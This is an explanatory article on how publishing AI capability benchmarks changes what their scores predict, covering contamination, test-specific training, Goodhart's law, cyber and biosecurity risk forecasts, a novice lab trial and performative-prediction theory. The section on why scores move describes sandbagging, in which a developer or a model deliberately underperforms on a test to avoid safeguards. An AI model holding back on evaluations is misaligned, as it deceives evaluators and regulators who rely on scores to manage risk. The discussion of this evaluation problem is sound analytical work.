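# Performative Stability of Capability Benchmarks: How Publishing a Test Changes What Its Scores Predict

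## How a published test can change the models it measures

A capability benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare artificial intelligence (AI) models. A capability is something a model can do when a person asks it to, such as translating a contract or finding a security flaw in a program. Companies and governments also use benchmark scores to estimate the harm a model might do after release. However, developers know the test and can train their next models with it in mind, which creates a problem familiar from school exams and economic statistics. A score of 70 may then go with more or less harm than it did before, so publishing an accurate forecast can cause it to fail.

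A prediction is performative if using or publishing it changes what it predicts. A forecasting rule is performatively stable if, after developers have responded to it, an evaluator who re-estimated it on the new data would get the same rule.

### Benchmarks, training and the audience for scores

*Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025) defines a benchmark as a combination of test datasets and metrics that a community of researchers chooses as a shared framework for comparing models. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2026) uses MNIST, one of the simplest benchmarks, as an illustration. The model is given a small grey image of a handwritten digit and has to name the digit, and its score is the share of correct answers. Current methods reach about 99.87 per cent, so the test no longer separates good models from each other.

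The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review by more than 100 independent experts, outlines two main stages in developing a general-purpose model. In pretraining, a developer runs the model through billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound over weeks or months, which produces a base model with broad but unrefined abilities. Post-training refines the base model, either with further training on chosen examples or with reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. For mathematics and code, a program can check the answer and assign the reward. Developers usually alternate between post-training and testing until the model meets their specifications. A published test can therefore influence a model accidentally, when someone copies its questions onto a web page that the developer later collects, or deliberately, when the developer uses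 the latest test results to choose training examples.

Developers care about scores because other people act on them. Funders were the first to do so. According to Freiesleben and Zezulka, the US defence research agency DARPA adopted shared tests with unseen evaluation data in the late 1980s, after years of disappointed promises, to find out whether the work it paid for was making progress. Private investors have much the same reason to look at scores today, and customers use them to choose between products. In *The Benchmark Trap*, Branford and Kraft (2026) count downloads, citations and public trust among the rewards for a winning laboratory, and note that journalists repeat the scores when they report on AI progress. Developers will spend money to win these rewards. Eriksson and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used hundreds of thousands of dollars' worth of computing to get a high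 score on one benchmark, ARC-AGI.

A high score can also subject a developer to more regulation. Under the European Union's AI Act, benchmarks help determine which general-purpose models count as posing systemic risk, and developers of those models have extra duties. Companies set similar requirements for themselves. Twelve published or updated frameworks in 2025 for managing risk as their models improve, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, and several added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological or chemical weapons. A developer may therefore want to show customers that a model is capable while assuring regulators that it is harmless, sometimes on closely related tests.

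### A ranking, a level, a forecast of harm

Suppose a public evaluator builds a test called Breach-100 from 100 programs, each with one hidden security flaw. A model's score is the number of programs it breaks into. Among models already on the market, the evaluator finds that those with scores of 30, 40 and 50 led to three, four and five serious break-ins a year. The evaluator uses these records to make a forecast rule. Under this rule, a model's score divided by ten is the expected number of serious break-ins a year, and a model with a forecast of six or more must have extra safeguards before release.

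A score of 50 on this test might be used to rank the model as better at such tasks than one that scored 40, to claim that it can break into about half of all programs of this sort, including ones outside the test, or to forecast that five serious break-ins a year will follow if people can use it. Freiesleben and Zezulka argue that a score supports none of these conclusions without further assumptions, and that more ambitious conclusions need more of them. Generalizing from the 100 programs to others of the same kind is safe, they say, if the test items are numerous enough, come at random from one population, and are independent of the model, but publishing the test puts that independence at risk.

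Rankings are the most stable of the three. When researchers rebuilt ImageNet, an image-recognition benchmark, with new pictures, models did about 11 to 14 per cent worse than on the original, but their order stayed the same. The researchers attributed the drop to subtle differences in how they had collected the pictures, because the newer models, which had had the longest to adapt to the old test, lost less. Rankings are less reliable when competitors are close. In a contest to predict the lives of American teenagers, also among Freiesleben and Zezulka's cases, redrawing the evaluation sample changed the winner at predicting school grades more than half the time.

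A claim about a level of capability also requires an argument that the tasks represent that ability. This argument is often missing. Branford and Kraft cite a review of 445 language-model benchmarks in which more than half either used a contested definition of what they were meant to measure or had no definition.

The forecast of harm is the most demanding because it must predict deployment risk, the expected harm from a model once people can use it, given the safeguards around it. That risk depends on factors that Breach-100 does not measure, such as who has access, what the developer's filters block and how quickly software companies repair their products. Predictive validity is how well a score forecasts a later outcome like this, which the test itself does not measure. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) treats it as a form of criterion validity, the agreement between a score and an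 outside measure, which for AI is performance in real use. Current tests do poorly by that measure. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evaluation gap" in which results before release do not reliably predict either usefulness or risk afterwards.

Freiesleben and Zezulka further require any decision rule based on a forecast to serve its purpose, treat subgroups fairly and have no undesirable effects on the wider system compared with the alternatives. Their example of an undesirable effect is a school test that changes what teachers teach. The evaluator behind Breach-100 cannot check the requirement about wider effects from past scores and break-ins, because it concerns what developers will do next.

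### The loop, one turn at a time

The evaluator publishes Breach-100 together with the rule. A developer called Alder wants a high score because it sells to security firms, which want a model that is good at finding flaws. Its current model scores 50 and leads to five break-ins a year. Alder writes several thousand practice programs with the same length, layout and types of flaw as the published ones, and in post-training it rewards the next model for breaking into them. The new model scores 70. Some of what it has learned is useful against any program, but the rest helps only with programs that resemble the test, such as a habit of searching first where the test's flaws are usually hidden. In the year after its release, the new model leads to six serious break-ins, compared with the seven that the rule predicted.

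Alder's competitors prepare in the same way. Two years later, the evaluator has records of new models that scored 60, 70 and 80 and led to five, six and seven break-ins respectively. The score that corresponds to a given number of break-ins has shifted by ten points because of test-specific effort, which is training that changes the score on one benchmark without an equal change in the capability it is meant to measure.

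The evaluator can now refit the rule, which means estimating it again on the new data. The new rule is to subtract ten from the score and divide by ten, and it fits the new models exactly. But the evaluator publishes this rule too. Developers must now add safeguards at a score of 70 instead of 60, and customers who hear about the ten-point discount may start asking for higher scores. Developers may respond by preparing more than before, which would make the new rule inaccurate as well. If they carry on as they were, the rule stays accurate on the data that its own use produced, and it is performatively stable. It may still not be the best rule available. Another rule might have led developers to put less effort into preparing for the test and ended with smaller errors. A rule is performatively optimal if no other rule does better when each is judged on the models that result from its own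 use.

The evaluator will often refit the rule late or not at all. Break-ins in this example are frequent enough to count, but for a rare catastrophe there may be no outcomes to fit a rule to. An evaluator who keeps the old rule will still forecast six break-ins for a model that scores 60, when the model actually leads to five, and will demand safeguards that the rule's own threshold does not justify.

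### Why a score moves

Alder's drill is only one possible cause of a changed score. The table starts from the same earlier model, with a score of 50 and five break-ins a year, and uses the original rule.

| Cause | Score of the new model | Forecast | Break-ins that follow |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Contamination | 70 | 7 | 5 |
| Training on the test task | 70 | 7 | 6 |
| Real capability gain | 70 | 7 | 7 |
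| Deliberate lowering | 50, though the model could reach 70 | 5 | 7 |

Contamination occurs when a benchmark's questions or answers appear in the training data. The model can then reproduce stored answers, which raises its score without making it perform better against other programs. Contamination can be unintentional, and outsiders find it hard to detect because most developers do not track or disclose it, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes.

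Training on the test task means training on material that resembles the benchmark but doesn't include its questions. Branford and Kraft distinguish it from contamination and mention a suspicion that developers do it for SWE-Bench, a programming test, by selecting training examples that closely match the test's own. American schools faced a similar problem around 1970. In Texarkana, private contractors whose pay depended on pupils' test gains taught the answers to items on the final test. Most people thought this was a scandal, but people disagreed about whether tutoring on similar items from other tests was acceptable. The line is hard to draw because practice usually teaches something. If Alder had varied its practice programs more widely, more of the gain would have carried over to real software, and at some point it would have counted as a real capability gain.

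Publishing a test can lead to real gains in capability. If developers respond to Breach-100 by working on a skill they had neglected, scores and harm rise together. The rule still forecasts harm correctly, even though publication has changed which models exist.

A developer with the opposite interest may deliberately lower its model's score. A hypothetical company, Birch, has a new model that would score 70 on Breach-100 and need extra safeguards, so Birch trains it to fail on programs in the style of the test. The model then scores 50, which gives a forecast of five break-ins when the actual number is seven, and no extra safeguards are added. Researchers call this sandbagging, a term that also covers a model holding back on a test without any instruction from its developer. For anyone worried about harm, this error is worse than Alder's because it makes a dangerous model look acceptable.

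The score is 70 in the rows for contamination, training on the test task and real gain, so the score alone does not distinguish them. Evaluators face this ambiguity in practice. By 2024 many leading models were scoring in the high 80s on MMLU, a widely used test of academic knowledge, and *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) leaves open whether their capabilities had really converged or their developers had all optimised toward the same target.

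### Publication or ordinary drift

The relation between score and harm can also change for reasons unrelated to the test. Suppose Alder's new model is a real improvement, but software companies start repairing flaws faster in the same year, and this alone reduces the harm from a model that scores 70 from seven break-ins to six. The evaluator's records would then show a score of 70, a forecast of seven break-ins, and an actual count of six, exactly as they did after the drill on lookalike programs.

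Performative change is the change that publication causes, as opposed to ordinary drift, which would have happened even if the evaluator had kept the rule private. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) recount in *Performative Prediction* that the economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani distinguished in 1954 between private predictions, which have no causal power, and public ones, which can alter the course of events. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner acknowledge that data shift for many reasons and that the theory isolates one of them, the effect of putting a predictive model to use. The basic version of the theory excludes drift by assuming that the same model always produces the same data, whenever someone deploys it.

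An evaluator cannot do this, but can partly answer the question by looking at models that developers finished before the test came out. Nobody can have trained those models for Breach-100, so if the break-ins they lead to also fall, something other than test preparation has changed. This check is still imperfect. Software companies may have sped up their repairs because the published forecast alarmed them, which would also be a performative effect, but one that comes through defenders rather than developers.

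If repairs are getting faster for reasons unrelated to the rule, the evaluator only has to refit the rule to keep up. But test preparation depends on the rule, so every refit gives developers something new to prepare for.

### What Goodhart's and Campbell's laws leave open

The British economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to collapse once authorities use them for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later restated this as the rule that a measure which becomes a target ceases to be a good measure. The American psychologist Donald Campbell held that the more people use a quantitative indicator for social decisions, the stronger the pressure to corrupt it and the more it distorts the process it should monitor. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) applies Goodhart's point to benchmarks, arguing that once developers optimise for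 a score, it increasingly measures the optimisation itself.

Neither law gives the size of the effect, which varies a great deal. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) presents a result that depends on the gap between the measure and the goal, particularly on how often that gap is extreme. When extreme gaps are rare, choosing the top scorers still picks out the better models. As extreme gaps become more common, selecting by score stops helping, and beyond that point pushing scores higher makes the true goal worse. On Breach-100, if preparation adds about ten points for every developer, the ranking holds and subtracting ten points corrects the forecast. If it adds fifty points for a few developers and nothing for the rest, those few take the top places and no single correction applied to every score can fix the forecast.

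The laws also don't cover whether the deterioration ends. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, agrees that gaming a classifier is an example of Goodhart's law but disputes that performative prediction is just the same law under a new name. Researchers in the field study a repeated two-step process in which a forecaster fits a model and the data then shift in response. They look for methods that produce models that work well on the data those models bring about. The evaluator of Breach-100 doesn't yet know whether the first ten-point correction will lead to another of ten points, one of two points, or none.

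## How benchmark scores are used to forecast harm

The evaluator behind Breach-100 could look up how many break-ins had followed each score. Real evaluators usually have no such record, so they connect scores to harm by arguing about what a weak model cannot do, chaining together estimates about attackers, or relying on expert judgement. These forecasts depend mostly on the further assumptions that Freiesleben and Zezulka ask for, which can be wrong even before any developer has prepared for the test.

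### Low scores as grounds for release

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework all tie decisions about releasing a model to risk thresholds. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual form as an if-then rule: if tests show that a model has reached a certain level of a dangerous capability, the company applies matching safeguards. These tests cover abilities that could help someone cause serious harm, for instance in biology or cyberattacks. The rule determines whether the safeguards apply, but it doesn't estimate deaths or financial losses.

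Until recently, a low score was strong evidence that a model was not dangerous. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, recounts that companies could point to biology benchmarks on which their models did worse than human experts. The assumption was that helping someone build a weapon takes at least the knowledge that the test covers, so a model that fails the test cannot help much. Being able to answer written questions about growing viruses is probably necessary for talking a beginner through the process, but it may not be enough. Models now beat the experts on most of these tests, so companies have lost an easy way to rule out danger, and a high score does not reliably show that a model is dangerous.

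Showing that a model is dangerous takes a different kind of study. Company frameworks largely agree on three conditions, according to *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026), an Amazon-led project. The people helped must be non-experts, the help must be reliable enough for them to make and use a weapon, and the model must give expert-level instruction that makes a material difference. That difference is usually called uplift. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) defines uplift as a change in human capability or performance attributable to AI access, and warns that the word presumes an improvement, which the evidence does not always support.

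Gupta and colleagues turned the conditions into a decision rule and tested it. People with a little relevant training wrote plans for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks, with either a model's help or ordinary internet search. Experts scored the plans without knowing which group had written them. By one measure, the model's instructions reached expert level in all four areas, but its help made enough difference to satisfy the rule only in the radiological plans. An evaluator who considered only the quality of the instructions would have flagged all four areas.

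The thresholds also change. Anthropic published its first policy in September 2023 and has revised it repeatedly, most recently with version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July 2026. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from August, lists new thresholds for automated AI research and for novel biological and chemical weapons. Even when people use the same threshold, they can disagree about whether a model has crossed it. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), reviewers with access to non-public data agreed with Anthropic that its mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

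A threshold rule misses a danger if a model scores below the threshold but then gives an attacker serious help. It raises a false alarm if a model crosses the threshold but would not have given an attacker serious help. Companies can seldom observe either error directly. A model that crosses the threshold gets extra safeguards, so if no attack follows, the safeguards may have worked or the model may never have been dangerous.

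### From solved puzzles to expected damage

Murray and colleagues, a team led from the risk-management organisation SaferAI, wanted an estimate of the risk itself. They built nine models of cyberattack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states, each of which ends in a sum of money:

expected annual damage = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

In an invented example, 100 attackers each try ten times a year, with a 5 per cent chance of success and $200,000 of damage per success, so the expected damage is $10 million a year. An attacker has to get through every step of the attack, from gaining entry to encrypting the victim's files, so the overall chance of success is the product of the chances at each step. Five steps with a 55 per cent chance each give about 5 per cent overall. If AI raises the chance at each step to 60 per cent and attracts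 another 20 attackers, the expected damage rises to nearly $19 million. Errors also multiply, so an analyst who overestimates the chance at each of the five steps by a tenth will overstate the expected damage by about 60 per cent.

The forecast uses scores from two benchmarks. Cybench has 40 puzzles from hacking contests, and measures each puzzle's difficulty by how long the fastest human team took to solve it. BountyBench has 40 real vulnerabilities for which companies had offered rewards. For each part of the formula, an expert estimates what the value would be if attackers had full use of a model that can solve tasks up to a certain difficulty. Nine cybersecurity experts did this for ransomware attacks on small companies. They gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their level of confidence. They then discussed their differences in a workshop and estimated again.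 A computer drew thousands of random values from the resulting ranges and combined them into a distribution of total damage.

Each expert made about 50 estimates for one type of attack. This was slow, so the researchers had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, simulate five different experts for the other eight types. An earlier pilot, *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), covered only one step of one phishing attack.

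At the best benchmark scores of October 2025, seven of the nine risk models predicted more damage than would be expected without AI. However, the models link scores to damage through experts' beliefs about how a puzzle-solving AI could help a criminal, and those beliefs differed greatly. For ransomware, which both human and simulated experts assessed, the humans predicted much larger increases in total risk, with differences of more than a factor of ten. One human expert gave the same estimate for every level of difficulty, implying that the score did not matter.

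The phishing model showed the largest increase over the level without AI, although neither benchmark tests the writing of deceptive messages. The simulated experts said this was because existing models could already write personal emails and collect information about targets. Those reasons may well be right, but they depend very little on a Cybench score.

The error of such a rule is the gap between predicted and actual losses. This gap is hard to measure even for ordinary cybercrime, because attackers publish almost nothing about failed attempts and many victims don't disclose successful ones. Murray and colleagues call their results illustrative and say that nobody should read them as forecasts. They also describe the mapping from capability to risk as static, which assumes that a given score implies the same risk for later models as it did for the models the experts had in mind. Test-specific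 effort would undermine that assumption.

### Asking experts what a score would mean

An evaluator can also skip the intermediate steps and ask how likely a disaster would be if models reached a certain result. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 people with strong records in general forecasting about the risk of a human-caused epidemic in 2028, accidental or deliberate, that would kill more than 100,000 people. The median expert put the risk at 0.3 per cent. The median rose to 1.5 per cent when the experts assumed that AI would match a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), a set of questions about troubleshooting laboratory experiments.

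Each expert decides how a correct answer on the VCT would lead to an outbreak, without having to state it, and makes assumptions about who would have access and what protections would be in place. Those assumptions can greatly affect the forecast. In another scenario, where AI enabled half of all non-experts to make live influenza virus, the median risk was 1.25 per cent. It fell to 0.4 per cent when the experts could assume both strong safeguards on AI models and compulsory screening by companies that sell synthetic DNA.

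A conditional forecast is also easy to misread as an estimate of cause and effect. An expert who imagines AI matching the best virologists by early 2026 is imagining a world of fast progress, in which models have probably improved at many other things too. The rise from 0.3 to 1.5 per cent may include the effects of those other improvements.

Most of the experts had thought that models would not match the top virologists until after 2030. But the Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the study, found with the biosecurity organisation SecureBio that OpenAI's o3 had already done so by April 2025. Most of the experts had therefore underestimated the speed of AI progress, but it is much harder to determine whether they were also wrong about the risk that follows from the score.

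### Correlation, calibration and errors at a threshold

Predictive validity has several measures, and a rule can do well on one and badly on another. Suppose a rule forecasts three, four and five break-ins a year for three models, which then lead to six, eight and ten. Correlation measures how closely two quantities rise and fall together, on a scale from −1 to 1, and here it is 1. Calibration measures how well forecasts match outcomes, and here it is very poor because the harm is always twice the forecast. A buyer who only wants to avoid the riskiest model can still use the rule, because it ranks the models correctly. But a regulator who requires safeguards for models forecast to cause six or more break-ins a year would require none, even though all three models reach that level.

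Probability forecasts are well calibrated if events given a 10 per cent chance happen about one time in ten. Checking this takes many forecasts with known outcomes, and *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* lists the lack of them among the main weaknesses of forecasting about advanced AI. For epidemics, collecting enough outcomes would take a very long time. If the yearly risk of such an epidemic is 0.3 per cent, the chance of ten years without one is 97 per cent, and if the risk is 1.5 per cent, the chance is still 86 per cent. Ten years without one would therefore do little to show which risk figure is more accurate.

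Evaluating a rule with a threshold also requires its miss rate (the share of dangerous models it fails to flag) and its false-alarm rate (the share of other models it flags). Suppose eight of 20 models are dangerous, meaning they would lead to six or more break-ins a year. If the rule flags six of those eight and three of the other twelve, both rates are 25 per cent. A lower threshold might catch all eight but flag six of the other twelve. The better threshold depends on how much harm a break-in does compared with an unnecessary safeguard, which can't be determined from data about the test.

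The balance changes again when dangerous models are rare. If only one model in a thousand were dangerous, a false-alarm rate of 25 per cent would mean about 250 false alarms for every dangerous model. An evaluator could avoid these false alarms by raising the threshold, but would then risk missing the dangerous model.

### Virology scores and beginners in a laboratory

Epidemics are too rare to check a forecast against, so researchers have instead studied whether AI helps beginners do the laboratory work required to make a virus. There are test scores, expert predictions and a randomised trial on this question.

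METR reports that o3 did better than 94 per cent of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), by November 2026 the model Beam was answering 52 per cent of the VCT correctly, compared with 21.1 per cent for human experts, and was tied for third place among 13 models.

For the trial reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with almost no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned 76 to use the internet without language models and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The researchers chose the models for their results on biology benchmarks, including the VCT, and arranged for the safety filters to be off. Participants had 39 four-hour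 sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. The main outcome was whether they finished three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a virus. They had to work out the methods and materials themselves.

While the nonprofit Active Site was running the trial, it asked for outside predictions. Parry, Williams and colleagues collected them from 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virologists and 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate forecasts), and reported them in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. The table shows the median prediction for the share of beginners who would finish all three tasks, and the figures Hong and colleagues assumed when planning the trial.

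| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Planning assumption | 18.8% | 40.4% |
| Result of the trial | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Five people finished with the internet alone and four with AI. The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. That interval is too wide to show that AI made no difference, although the result is often summarised that way. It includes the typical forecaster's expectation that AI would multiply the success rate by 27/12, or 2.25. Because so few people finished in either group, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a true doubling of the odds of success.

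The forecast success rates were clearly too high. At 27 per cent, about 21 of the 77 people with AI would have finished, but only four did. The virologists, who know the most about the work, made the least accurate forecasts.

The less demanding outcomes looked better for AI. In cell culture, 68.8 per cent of participants succeeded with AI and 55.3 per cent without it, a difference that just missed statistical significance. The AI group also got further at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. In an analysis added afterwards, Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks and estimated that AI multiplies success on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95 per cent credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. A modest benefit is therefore more likely than none, and a very large one is unlikely for the models of mid-2025.

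Results are quite different for tasks done on a computer. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, cites a study with eight sets of biological tasks on which beginners with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as beginners with only the internet. Those tasks resemble the benchmarks, so it is unsurprising that benchmark scores anticipate the result. Planning studies with older models found much less benefit from AI. An OpenAI evaluation of GPT-4 with 100 participants showed at most a mild, non-significant gain, and a RAND exercise in which teams planned biological attacks showed no significant difference. The same virology score can therefore forecast beginners' performance on written problems well but their performance in the laboratory poorly.

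The trial's results also slightly lowered the median forecast of an actual outbreak. Parry and colleagues asked their forecasters for the probability of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 that killed at least 100,000 people or did $1 trillion of damage. The median estimate was 0.3 per cent. Of the 65 who answered again after hearing the results, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 kept it and nine raised it, and the median fell to 0.2 per cent.

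These answers are hard to reconcile with the conditional forecasts of the year before. The earlier experts had forecast a risk of 1.5 per cent if AI matched the top virologists. By the time of Parry and colleagues' survey, o3 had already done so, yet the median forecast was 0.3 per cent, the same as the earlier baseline. Parry and colleagues also asked about a hypothetical repeat of the trial in which 25 per cent succeeded with AI and 5 per cent without. That raised the median only to 0.7 per cent, although a fivefold gain in the laboratory is far more direct evidence of danger than a good test result. Differences in the panels' members and questions may explain some of the gap. Even so, the comparison gives little reason to treat the rise from 0.3 to 1.5 per cent as a stable relationship between VCT scores and risk.

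### Why a high score went with so little help

Hong and colleagues suggest several reasons, none of which requires a developer to have trained a model for the test. Experts write the questions in benchmarks like the VCT in technical language, but a beginner may not know what to ask or notice when an answer is wrong. Some of the work is also hard to learn from text, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. Poor use of the models may also have contributed, since 40 per cent of the AI group never uploaded a picture. However, people who used AI more did not do better at cell culture, so more practice with it might not have helped much.

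The models also gave bad advice. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, a November 2026 reanalysis by SecureBio and RAND, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans reviewed the participants' chats and notebooks for the DNA assembly task. Under the original coding, 56 people in the AI group appeared to have chosen the right pieces of DNA and 12 of them to have then succeeded, so poor manual skill looked like the main obstacle. But many had ordered several wrong pieces along with the right ones and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 had both the right pieces and the right method at their last attempt. If the 12 successes came from those 29, the success rate for the manual part was as high as 41 per cent, about twice the rate implied by the original coding.

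Wrong advice from a model is easier to fix than a lack of manual skill. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes that held people back in 2025. An evaluator who discounted virology scores because of the 2025 trial could therefore now be underestimating the danger. This could happen even if no developer had ever looked at the VCT, so it would be ordinary drift in the sense used in the previous section.

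Suppose an evaluator first compares a virology score with laboratory results in 2027, after developers have spent a year training their models on similar questions, and finds that the score predicts three times as much help as beginners actually get. The evaluator cannot tell how much of that error came from the training without knowing how accurate the score was beforehand. If it already predicted twice as much help as beginners got, the training can account for at most the increase from two to three times, and perhaps for less if the models or their users changed in the meantime.

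METR puts the cost of the trial at $1.9 million, compared with an estimated $0.4 million for building the VCT, and says a team of four worked on it for over a year. Four new frontier models came out while the trial was running. METR therefore proposes laboratory trials about twice a year, each covering several models, with benchmarks for the releases in between. This would work only for models that a company can still restrict after release, because a trial that finds a danger months later is of little use once anyone can download the model.

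## The theory of predictions that change their target

An evaluator who corrects a forecast rule after each new set of outcomes needs to know whether the corrections will get smaller. Economists faced this problem long before AI benchmarks existed. In 1928 Oskar Morgenstern argued that nobody could reliably forecast the economy, because a forecast with enough authority would change it. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe the answer that Grunberg, Modigliani and Simon gave in 1954.

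Suppose a published forecast of a candidate's vote share affects that share. The result cannot be below a forecast of 0 per cent or above a forecast of 100 per cent. If it changes continuously with the forecast, at least one forecast in that range must be exactly right. For example, if the candidate would get 40 per cent after a forecast of zero, and gains one point for every five points in the forecast, a forecast of 50 per cent comes true.

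### A rule and the data it produces

The 1954 argument concerns a single number that a good enough forecaster could predict exactly, whereas a statistical rule usually covers many cases and gets most of them slightly wrong. In *Performative Prediction*, the paper that started the field in machine learning, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) worked out what happens to such rules when their predictions change the outcomes they predict.

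The symbol θ stands for the adjustable numbers in a rule. In the rule for Breach-100, these are the amount to subtract from the score and the number to divide by. Z is a single case, which consists of what the forecaster knows beforehand (a model's score) and the outcome (the break-ins that follow). The loss ℓ(Z; θ) measures how badly the rule with numbers θ does on case Z, for instance by the squared difference between forecast and outcome.

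The response map D(θ) gives the distribution of cases that appears after someone has put rule θ to use. In ordinary statistics this distribution is the same for every rule. Here it can vary with the rule, so a forecaster should judge each rule on the data that its own use produces. The average loss on those data is the performative risk:

PR(θ) = E[ℓ(Z; θ)], with Z drawn from D(θ)

Because θ appears both in the loss and in the source of the data, it helps to separate the two. The decoupled risk is the average loss of one rule, θ′, on the data that another rule, θ, has produced:

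DPR(θ, θ′) = E[ℓ(Z; θ′)], with Z drawn from D(θ)

A forecaster who refits after using θ keeps the data fixed and looks for the θ′ with the lowest decoupled risk. A rule is stable if this search leads back to the same rule, and optimal if no other rule has a lower performative risk:

stable: θ_PS is the θ′ that minimises DPR(θ_PS, θ′)

optimal: θ_PO is the θ that minimises DPR(θ, θ)

A forecaster can test a rule for stability by refitting it to data already in hand and checking whether the new rule does any better. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner point out that optimality has no such simple test, since one generally cannot tell from data collected under one rule how well another would do once in use.

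### A coin that responds to its forecast

Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference with a biased coin. Each coin has a visible mark X, which is either +1 or −1. The forecaster announces that the chance of heads is 1/2 + θX, and the announcement itself affects the coin, so that the true chance becomes

1/2 + μX + εθX

Here μ is the bias the coin would have anyway, and ε is how strongly it responds to the forecast. Suppose both are 0.2. A coin marked +1 then lands heads 70 per cent of the time if the forecaster announces even odds (θ = 0). Someone who fits a rule to those tosses will choose θ = 0.2 and announce 70 per cent, but this raises the true chance to 74 per cent. Refitting gives θ = 0.24, which raises the chance to 74.8 per cent, and the next refit gives θ = 0.248.

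| Rule | θ | Forecast for a coin marked +1 | True chance of heads | Average squared error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary solution | 0.2 | 70% | 74% | 0.1940 |
| After one refit | 0.24 | 74% | 74.8% | 0.1886 |
| After two refits | 0.248 | 74.8% | 74.96% | 0.1877 |
| Stable rule | 0.25 | 75% | 75% | 0.1875 |
| Optimal rule | 0.333 | 83.3% | 76.7% | 0.1833 |

The stable rule has to reproduce itself, so θ = μ + εθ, which gives θ = μ/(1 − ε) = 0.25. To find the optimal rule, the forecaster has to write the error as a function of θ, including the effect of θ on the coin:

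PR(θ) = 1/4 − 2μθ + (1 − 2ε)θ²

This is lowest at θ = μ/(1 − 2ε), or about 0.333.

The optimal rule gives a forecast of 83.3 per cent when the true chance is only 76.7 per cent, because exaggerating the forecast makes the coin more lopsided and therefore easier to predict. The squared error comes from the randomness of the toss, which is greatest for a fair coin, and the gap between the forecast and the true chance. The stable rule has no gap, but its coin is fairly random. Compared with the stable rule, exaggerating reduces the error from randomness slightly more than it increases the error from the gap. If the loss compared the forecast with the true chance instead of with the toss, the stable rule would have no error and would also be optimal.

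A forecaster cannot find this advantage by refitting. On tosses made under the stable rule, the optimal rule has an error of 0.1944, higher than the stable rule's 0.1875. The optimal rule does better only after the forecaster has announced it and the coins have changed. Even a forecaster who started at 0.333 would lose the advantage by refitting, because refitting would move the forecast to 0.267, then 0.253, and eventually 0.25.

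This coin makes forecasts partly self-fulfilling. Fybish and Susnjak (2025), in *When Predictions Shape Reality*, contrast self-fulfilling forecasts with self-negating ones, such as a hospital's prediction that a patient will soon have to return, which prompts follow-up care that prevents the return. If the coin moved away from the forecast with the same strength (ε = −0.2), the refits would go from 0.2 to 0.16 and then to 0.168, overshooting each time before settling at 0.167. The optimal rule would then understate the bias, at 0.143, because announcing a larger bias would make the coin more random.

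### When refitting settles down

Whether the corrections shrink depends on how strongly the data respond. Perdomo and colleagues call a response map ε-sensitive if a change in the rule never moves the data by more than ε times the size of that change:

W(D(θ), D(θ′)) ≤ ε‖θ − θ′‖

W is the earth mover's distance, the least work needed to turn one distribution into another, where work is the amount of probability moved times the distance it moves. In the coin example, raising θ by 0.1 changes the result of at most two tosses in a hundred.

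Their main theorem also requires two conditions on the loss. It must be smooth, meaning that its slope changes by at most β times any change in the rule or the data. It must also be strongly convex, meaning that it curves upwards as a function of θ, with a curvature of at least γ. If ε is less than γ/β, there is exactly one stable rule, and refitting converges to it from any starting point. Each refit multiplies the remaining distance by at most εβ/γ.

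The proof compares two rules before and after one round of refitting. If the rules are a distance d apart, the data they produce are at most εd apart. Smoothness then limits the difference between the slopes of the two loss functions to βεd. Because the loss functions have curvature γ, their lowest points, which are the refitted rules, are at most βεd/γ apart. The refitted rules are therefore closer together than the original two whenever εβ/γ is below one, and repeated refitting converges to the same rule from any starting point. For the coin, β and γ are equal, so the distance to 0.25 falls by a factor of five each time, from 0.05 to 0.01 to 0.002.

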